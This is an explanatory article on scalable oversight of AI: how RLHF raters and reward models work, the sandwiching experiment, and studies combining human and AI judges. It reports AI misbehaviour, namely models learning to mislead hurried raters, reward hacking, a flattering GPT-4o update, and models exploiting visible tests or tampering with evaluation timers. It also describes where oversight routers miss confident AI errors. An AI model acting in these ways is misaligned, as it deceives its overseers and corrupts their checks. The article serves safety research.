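# Scalable Oversight of Advanced AI: Research Agendas and the Case for Keeping Humans in the Loop

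## What it means to oversee an AI system more capable than its overseers

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks where unaided people cannot reliably judge the output. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. The problem arises from how developers train chat models. In a crucial step, a person judges the model's output, and training then pushes the model towards what the person approved. This works tolerably well when the person can tell good output from bad, but much less well when, for example, they have ten minutes to review a week's worth of code.

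### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

A chat model starts as a network that predicts the next word in a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines this last step, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training process scores them with reward signals, then updates the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

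Much of that rating traces back to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater, often paid per item, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Human verdicts cost too much to collect for every answer the model writes in training, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks and let it stand in for them. The usual recipe, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $r$ and treats a pick as a noisy comparison of two scores:

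$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores. When one answer leads by one point, the model predicts that it will get 73% of the picks, and when it leads by two points, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions match the raters' recorded picks. The chat model then trains against the scores, with no person judging its answers.

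*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human judges it correct, and what the reward model predicts the human would say. Training optimizes only the reward model's prediction, so where the three differ, the model gets better at producing answers predicted to win approval rather than correct ones.

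### How a blind spot becomes a trained behaviour

Suppose a model writes a long change to a company's billing code. The rater can't read all of it in ten minutes, so he skims it and runs a few simple tests. He gives the same mark to a change that works and a change that fails only on unusually large orders. Over thousands of updates, the model is rewarded for whatever helps code pass a quick test, but not for handling large orders correctly. This can happen without anyone intending deception. It is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its own vision.

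Wen and colleagues built a version of the code case. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the model was trained, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. The trained model's faulty code was also harder to read. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

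The effect that Wen and colleagues report is probably inflated. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious faults, most of them in a companion experiment on questions about long stories. The training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human trials, but they found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which could by itself push a model towards dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on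 human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

A case from a commercial product is harder to explain away. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. (Users' clicks are a different thing from paid raters' comparisons, as Chandna and colleagues point out, so the case does not transfer directly to ordinary RLHF.)

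The same drift can start with paid raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a rater bias that leads a reward model to score agreement with the user above correctness. Training against that reward then amplifies the agreement. Adding raters and comparing their answers catches only the errors that raters make separately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who label under the same conditions may share a bias, and then their matching labels look like a sign of quality.

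### Two definitions of the problem

Amodei and colleagues introduced the term scalable oversight for a fairly modest problem, how to get safe behaviour from an agent with limited access to the true objective. For their cleaning robot, the true objective is roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training attempt, so training relies on substitutes that are easy to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. One remedy they proposed was to show the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and have it learn which substitutes predict that reward.

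In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reframed scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its human overseers at most of the skills a job requires.

In the 2016 definition, the overseer can recognize a good result but doesn't have time to check every one. In the 2022 definition, she may lack the ability to judge the result, and more time won't necessarily help. An overseer who is short of time can save the slowest checks for the cases where they teach the most, but one who lacks the ability needs a way to get trustworthy information from a system that nobody yet has grounds to trust. In practice the two problems overlap, because nobody with only ten minutes will find a flaw that takes a specialist a month to find. People also still use the term "scalable oversight" loosely. BlueDot,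 which runs a course on AI alignment, offers its own definition and remarks that the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers.

### Where oversight happens, and on which tasks

Developers oversee a system in training, in evaluation before release, and while it is in use. In training, raters' judgments become rewards, so the model learns from any mistake they repeat. In evaluation, developers decide whether to release the model. During use, they decide whether to allow an action or whether someone should investigate it afterwards. In the GPT-4o episode, a training signal helped produce the model's flattery, evaluation did not catch it, and OpenAI confirmed it by monitoring early use.

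Speed matters most in monitoring. A slow judgment in training costs money, but a delay in monitoring either stops an agent's work until someone approves it or gives the agent time to do damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents already take too many actions, too quickly, for the legally responsible human to keep up, even when that person oversees a single agent. If other AI agents do the monitoring, they are subject to the same risks.

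Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem, but passing the check doesn't guarantee that a model did the task properly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) collects cases, several from the nonprofit evaluator METR, in which models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or tampered with the evaluation timer. It also cites a benchmark on which one DeepSeek model exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs, while a related model with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Developers can still fix a flawed test once they find it.

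Other tasks, like writing a short email, have no automatic check, but people can easily judge the results. Scalable oversight is mostly about hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack a reliable automatic check and which people can't reliably judge either. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of advice on designing an experiment, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment.

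### The family of methods

Most proposals are meant to strengthen the judge. The simplest is an AI critic, a model that reads another model's output and points out possible flaws to the person judging it. Critics can also work while someone is using an AI system. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between a user and a possibly misaligned AI system and, after each turn, either sends the user a private warning or stays silent.

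Task decomposition breaks a job into pieces small enough to check. A person would have to read a whole book to judge a summary of it, but only one page to judge a summary of that page. Chapter summaries can then be based on page summaries. Many problems, however, are hard to divide this way. A related idea, process supervision, scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and code.

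In recursive reward modelling, people train an AI assistant to help them evaluate outputs, use the improved evaluations to train a better system, and then use that system as the next assistant. The process still rests on human judgement, but each round adds another layer of AI assistance between that judgement and the output.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who only needs to follow the argument. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

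Weak-to-strong training relies on a strong model to outperform its weak supervisor, without making the supervisor any stronger. Researchers take a strong model that already has the relevant knowledge and train it on a weaker model's error-ridden labels, to see whether it learns the task or copies the errors. In experiments OpenAI published in 2023, the strong model often did better than its supervisor, though the results varied considerably by task.

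AI raters can also follow written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model compares responses in place of human raters. This is cheap and covers many cases, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

An evaluation can combine human and AI judgment by showing a rater the AI system's view before she decides, or by collecting separate verdicts and choosing between them item by item. Either method outperforms the better judge alone only if the human and the AI system make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which verdict to trust. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

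*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process supervision for deployed agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Scalable oversight is loosely defined, though, and some people count constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

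### The sandwiching experiment of 2022

If overseers can't tell whether an answer is right, they can't tell whether their method of oversight worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that neither lay people nor the model can do reliably alone. The lay people use the oversight method being tested to try to get good work out of the model, without help from the specialists, who then grade the result. The lay people stand in for humanity overseeing a more capable system, except that in the experiment the specialists can check the answers.

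Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. They used answer keys instead of live specialists. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story. The researchers tested a very simple method, in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant and then chose an answer.

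| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Specialists or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either they or the model did alone. They achieved this by asking the model for definitions before asking for an answer, restarting the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again, and demanding quotations they could look up in the story.

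The result is encouraging but comes from a small study, with five participants per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded one person from each group for outperforming the model unaided, which violated the study's design. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, feedback that real overseers won't have. Participants were also overconfident. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, and the group answers given with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

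### Why the problem is pressing now

Sandwiching requires specialists who are more capable than the model, and fewer people now meet that requirement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If a model produces work that would take a skilled person 20 hours, a reviewer with ten minutes to check it has less than one per cent of that time.

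METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Everyday work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at a stricter 80% success rate, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If Naam is right, corrections this large mean there is somewhat more time, but the horizons are still growing.

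Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI help with judging is therefore weakest on tasks that lack an automatic check, where human raters need it most.

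## Fact-checking with human and AI raters: the Google DeepMind experiments

Fact-checks cannot be verified automatically, but a trained specialist with a search engine can usually determine whether a claim is true. This makes fact-checking a convenient task for testing whether a person and an AI system judge better together than apart. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while Google DeepMind's experiments were still running, added that judging whether a claim is true depends less on opinion than judging the quality of an answer does. The set-up resembled sandwiching because the human raters were worse at fact-checking than the AI system, which was worse than the specialists who supplied the ground truth.

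In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), the meta-analysis of 106 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the person was the better judge and to reduce it when the AI system was. The AI system was better at DeepMind's task, so these earlier results suggested that adding human raters would reduce performance.

### The task and the two kinds of rater

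*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged one sentence at a time. In an answer about why some lakes turn green, for example, they might check the sentence saying that nitrogen and phosphorus fertilize algae. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as ground truth.

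The human raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters worked in one-hour sessions and could look things up online.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written step by step. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, and picked out quotations. Then it explained what the evidence showed and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the search results. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs (about a third) and took the most common verdict of the rest.

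Working alone, the AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the average person on 75.1%. A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues give 84.7% in an appendix for what seems to be the same vote, but both figures are lower than the AI rater's.

### Routing by confidence

Even a weaker judge can help if there is a way to find the cases on which it is stronger. To find these cases, the researchers used the AI rater's confidence, which they measured by how often its runs agreed, not by asking the model how sure it was. For example, if 30 of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 91%. The method depends on this measure tracking the model's real accuracy, which it did fairly well.

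They then set a threshold of 62%. When the AI rater's confidence was above it, the AI verdict stood. At or below it, the human majority decided. That sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On those sentences the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose by the share of sentences sent to people, multiplied by their advantage on them:

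$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The combination therefore reached 89.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI rater alone. People corrected about 30 more errors than they introduced. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and people needed to review less than a sixth of the material.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same data on which they reported the result, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. But a range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI rater, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold. The researchers left testing how well it works on new sentences to future work.

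### What to show the rater

The next experiment tested whether AI help could make people better at fact-checking the uncertain sentences. This was in doubt because the AI rater was worse at these sentences than the people it was helping. Of ten separate groups, one worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's output, with warnings that it might be misleading.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without an explanation or verdict, was the only kind of help that raised average accuracy by a statistically significant amount. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, against 67.3% for the unaided group. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). Raters who saw everything except the confidence score reached 69.8%, which was not clearly better than working unaided.

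The averages don't show most of what happened, so Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right (%) | Accuracy, AI wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

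(The 45% is not a published figure, but follows from the other numbers in its row.)

When people saw the AI rater's explanation and verdicts, they became much better at agreeing with it when it was right and much worse at catching its mistakes. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall score understates how much this over-reliance harms oversight, where people are involved to catch the AI rater's mistakes. Adding the confidence score did not eliminate the over-reliance. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also produced over-reliance. When people saw only the verdict, the drop in their ability to catch mistakes was too small to distinguish from chance.

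This is probably because the assistant's quotations can be good even when the conclusion it draws from them is bad. Suppose the assistant finds the right web page about vitamin C in strawberries but misreads the figure. A rater who sees the quoted figure can still reach the right answer, while one who sees only a fluent summary based on the misreading has to do extra work to re-examine the argument. Jain and colleagues suggest something like this but did not test it directly, because they recorded only whether the assistant's final verdict was right, not whether its evidence was.

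In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI rater got wrong, with 67.1% accuracy instead of 61.4%, but those who saw the explanation and verdicts still over-relied on them.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts do harm. Quotations produced the only significant improvement among nine comparisons with the unaided group (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, chance would still produce a result that strong about one time in five. The over-reliance result had p-values below 0.001 for the fullest displays.

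### What happened when the raters improved

Jain and colleagues also combined the two methods, sending uncertain sentences to people who could see the quotations. Accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than when such sentences went to unaided raters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the unaided ratings came from the first round, while the assisted round was open to everyone who had taken part since, so many of its raters may have had practice.

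A later round put the assisted and unaided groups side by side, again drawing on the whole pool of earlier participants. The advantage all but vanished:

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI rater alone) | 87.7 |
| Unaided people | 90.3 |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5 |
| People with the full AI output, including confidence | 88.9 |

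Unaided individuals were now right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Practice, or the return of the keener participants, had raised their accuracy about as much as the quotations had raised the earlier group's. Showing these better raters the full AI output lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing therefore still worked when the raters improved, and even gained a little, but the case for assistance did not hold up. An organisation that employs experienced raters might get more from training them than from building them an assistant.

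### A second fact-checking study

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* while studying a different question, how to divide work between an AI fact-checker and people who may respond badly to its advice. Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia. They could open a Google search with one click and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI fact-checker was GPT-4o without internet access. The only help it gave was the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

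Their method rests on a single curve. Let $x$ be the probability the AI system reports and $V(x)$ the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing it. Following the AI system blindly gives an accuracy of $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. A statement should therefore go to a person only when

$$V(x) > \max(x,\, 1-x)$$

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI system reported 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. They beat it whenever $x$ lay between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they did worse than if they had simply copied its answer. A new experiment two months later then tested the arrangements that the curve favoured:

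| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9 |
| People who see the AI probability on every statement | 72.3 |
| AI alone | 73.3 |
| AI decides confident cases, unaided people decide the rest | 74.7 |
| AI decides confident cases, people who see its probability decide the rest | 74.9 |

Sending uncertain cases to people and showing them the AI system's probability gained 1.6 points over the AI system alone, the same as DeepMind's first gain. Nearly all of this came from the routing. Showing people the probability added 0.2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It helped so little because people only received cases the AI system was uncertain about, and being told that a statement is 57% likely to be true isn't much help in judging it.

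These participants made the opposite mistake to DeepMind's raters, trusting the AI system too little. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model of how people weigh evidence, correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI system would add only 0.1. (An earlier study of radiologists had found the reverse, so professionals may behave differently.)

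The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A bare probability is easier to override than a written explanation with citations, especially for someone who has just searched the web and feels sure of the answer. DeepMind's raters also under-trusted the AI rater in one respect, since no display raised their accuracy above 86% on the sentences where it was right. The economists never tried showing quotations, so their study doesn't rule out that good evidence helps. In their study, seeing the probability raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% when they had to decide every statement, but it added almost nothing when the AI system was already deciding the confident cases.

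In a version of the paper dated August 2026, the economists estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would improve on full automation by only about 0.4 points. The economists ran no new human trials for this estimate and assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's in 2024. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors by hand, they judged that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, so the uncertainty about the right answers is larger than the 0.4-point gain.

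### How DeepMind's team read the result

The field was used to seeing combinations of humans and AI fall short, so any gain over a stronger AI rater was good news. But the gain was small, and according to a news report from August 2026, it discouraged some members of the team. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the approach. His colleagues disagreed, and he left the team and continued the research in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself.

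If people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, the combination would have reached about 93.5%, so the first experiment achieved little more than a quarter of the improvement possible at that threshold. The same figures imply that about 125 of the AI rater's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. No person would have seen those sentences, so better raters or a better assistant could not have caught the errors. Catching them would require a different signal for when to call in a person, which Jain and colleagues name as a promising direction for research. They also expect people to remain necessary for reasons other than factual accuracy, including that human values have to come from humans.

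Fact-checking may also have been a favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone across a wider range of tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people given AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI system's errors.

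## Do human and AI judges correct each other's errors? The 2026 tests

Google DeepMind's experiments covered one task, fact-checking, and one AI rater. Jain continued the research in his own time and expanded it into two larger studies, which he led with participants in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. Both studies appeared in 2026 and tested whether, on many kinds of task, people and AI systems make different enough mistakes for one to correct the other.

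### A wider test and a smaller gain

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. Some tested graduate-level science or required a web search, some were about long stories, and some asked whether a conversation contained deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people answered each one, from a pool of more than 420 recruited through Prolific. The researchers dropped one dataset on which the model was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

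The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from luck. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely above the 5% rate at which a standard significance test gives a false positive when there is no effect.

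People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by at most about nine points. The routing rules sent people very few of those questions and left 93% to 99% of all decisions with the model. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People were mostly adopting correct answers, with little sign that they got better at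 rejecting wrong ones.

In a second method, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and passed the uncertain ones to a person. This helped with questions that break down into separate look-ups. But the final answers to all 17 deception questions in the test were wrong, which is worse than guessing. The model had created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

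### Choosing tasks that models get wrong

For the second study, Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where models still make many mistakes. They reviewed more than forty datasets and kept those that resembled real oversight work, had reference answers at least 90% accurate, and were free to use. They also required that a screening model score below 70%. They rejected many datasets because models had become too good at them. On one test of finding backdoors in code, the screening model scored 95.8%.

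Eight datasets remained, with 3,957 items in all. The 416 raters, again Prolific workers, had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should obey or refuse a command, whether an AI system's last message was deceptive, which of two replies a user had preferred, or whether an AI agent's activity log showed sabotage. The largest dataset asked which of four statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item unaided, three others judged it with one kind of AI help, and three more with a second kind, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The researchers took the most common answer among the three raters as the human verdict and compared it with verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

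Because of the 70% rule, the results describe tasks on which models do badly, so they can't show how often people would catch an AI system's mistakes in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues did nearly the opposite, preferring datasets on which AI systems clearly outperform lay people. This difference in selection could by itself explain why the second study found more for people to correct. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash was a leading model by the time the study appeared in October 2026, and a stronger model would probably leave fewer errors to fix.

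### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unaided people on 62.5%. These totals don't reveal whether either could correct the other, which depends on the items that exactly one of them got right. Let $A = 1$ when the AI system is right on an item and $A = 0$ when it is wrong, and define $H$ in the same way for the human verdict. Shi and colleagues then define the opportunity $\Omega$ and the risk $R$:

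$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity is the share of items on which switching from the AI verdict to the human one would correct an error. The risk is the share on which switching would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For Sonnet and unaided people, the items divide as follows:

| Share of items (%) | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 (opportunity) |
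| People wrong | 15.5 (risk) | 22.0 |

An oracle router, which picks the right verdict whenever either source has it, would fail only where both are wrong:

$$O = \Pr(A=1) + \Omega = 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0\%$$

That is 12.7 points better than Sonnet and 15.5 points better than the people. Since a combination is only worth having if it beats the better source, the gain that counts is 12.7 points. For any two judges, this gain is the smaller of opportunity and risk. Both judges get credit for the items they both answer correctly, so the more accurate judge is the one with more items that it alone gets right. All the oracle can add to that judge's score is the items that only the weaker judge gets right:

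$$O - \max\{\Pr(H=1), \Pr(A=1)\} = \min\{\Omega, R\}$$

However, lucky guesses inflate the oracle's score. If every item were a yes-or-no question and a coin replaced the people, the coin would be right on half of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong. That opportunity of about 17% is larger than the people's 12.7%, but no router could use it. Some unknown part of the human opportunity must also come from lucky guesses.

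The pattern of disagreements is better evidence that people make a real contribution. On one group of robot commands, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Part of this difference came from people's general caution, since they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that people rightly accepted. Even so, people were right in 49 of these disagreements and Sonnet in 17. All the unaided judgements on robot commands came from just 11 people, so a few careful individuals may account for much of the result.

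### How different are the mistakes?

If human and AI errors were unrelated, people and Sonnet would both be wrong on about 13% of the items (37.5% of 34.7%). They were both wrong on 22%, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. Those nine extra points are subtracted from the opportunity, which would otherwise have been almost 22%.

Researchers usually summarise this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. On the items held back for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People were about as accurate as Gemini on these items (64.6% against 64.9%) but complemented Sonnet better, which is the study's strongest evidence for involving people at all. An oracle that picked the correct answer whenever either judge had it would score 74.9% with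 Sonnet and Gemini, and 79.1% with Sonnet and people.

A different second model might have done as well, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The error correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. The 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini matches the top of that range, and the 0.41 between people and a model is close to the average. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gap between 0.41 and 0.60 depends heavily on which models and tasks the researchers chose.

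Kohli also converts correlations into a number of independent votes. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. By the same formula, Sonnet and the human raters together are worth 1.4 votes, and Sonnet and Gemini 1.25. People are the better addition, by about a sixth of a vote.

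### Why routers capture so little

A real router has to choose without seeing the answers. Its accuracy is that of the AI system, plus the errors it rescues by sending items to people, minus the right answers it overturns:

$$\Pr(A=1) + \Pr(\text{sent to people}, H=1, A=0) - \Pr(\text{sent to people}, H=0, A=1)$$

A hypothetical example shows how these can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 items are divided in the proportions above, and a router sends 200 of them to people. On 112 of those, people and Sonnet are both right or both wrong, so the routing makes no difference. People correct Sonnet's error on 45 and overturn its right answer on 43. The 45 corrections are more than a third of the 127 errors that people could correct, but accuracy rises only from 65.3% to 65.5%.

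One router in the study used statistical predictions of whether Sonnet and the people would each be right. It sent people 83 more items than a simpler rule did. Sending those extra items to people corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a method of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results upward. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

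The results look slightly better when the researchers pool all the test items, so that large datasets count for more. One simple rule chose between Sonnet and the three unaided raters by checking which was more consistent, Sonnet across its five answers or the raters with one another. It scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone, a statistically significant difference. So routing can help a little, but this rule gained about one of the twelve percentage points available.

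Sonnet's confidence was a fair guide to its own accuracy. When one of its right answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. But routing a question to people helps only if they would do better, and a model's confidence is often low because the question is hard for everybody. When Sonnet's own answers were split and people disagreed with it, people were right more often on cultural questions (33 to 17) but less often on reasoning puzzles (11 to 17).

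Confident mistakes are a bigger problem for oversight. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot commands, people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the consistency rule left every one of these cases with Sonnet. Another kind of router, an AI system that read each question and decided who should answer it, did no better on such items. Across the robot-safety, deception and sabotage datasets, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by both kinds of router, compared with 3 to 4% on the other five datasets. DeepMind's fact-checking system had the same weakness, with more than half of its errors above the confidence threshold.

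### Help that hid a loss

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping human raters before they answered. In the first, Sonnet proposed three candidate answers with a short argument for each. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so that raters couldn't just pick the model's favourite. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then either split the unresolved parts again or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

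Judged by overall accuracy, neither method made much difference:

| People's accuracy (%) | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All items | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| **Subtasks delegated by Gemini** | | |
| All items | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2 | 21.8 |

With candidate answers, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right and fell by 16.1 points on those it got wrong. Sonnet was right on nearly two-thirds of the items, so the smaller gain almost cancelled the larger loss:

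$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8 \text{ points}$$

The same thing happened with delegated subtasks, except that the gain slightly outweighed the loss. The loss is what matters for oversight. These figures imply that candidate answers cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an oracle router would have scored about 72% instead of 78%.

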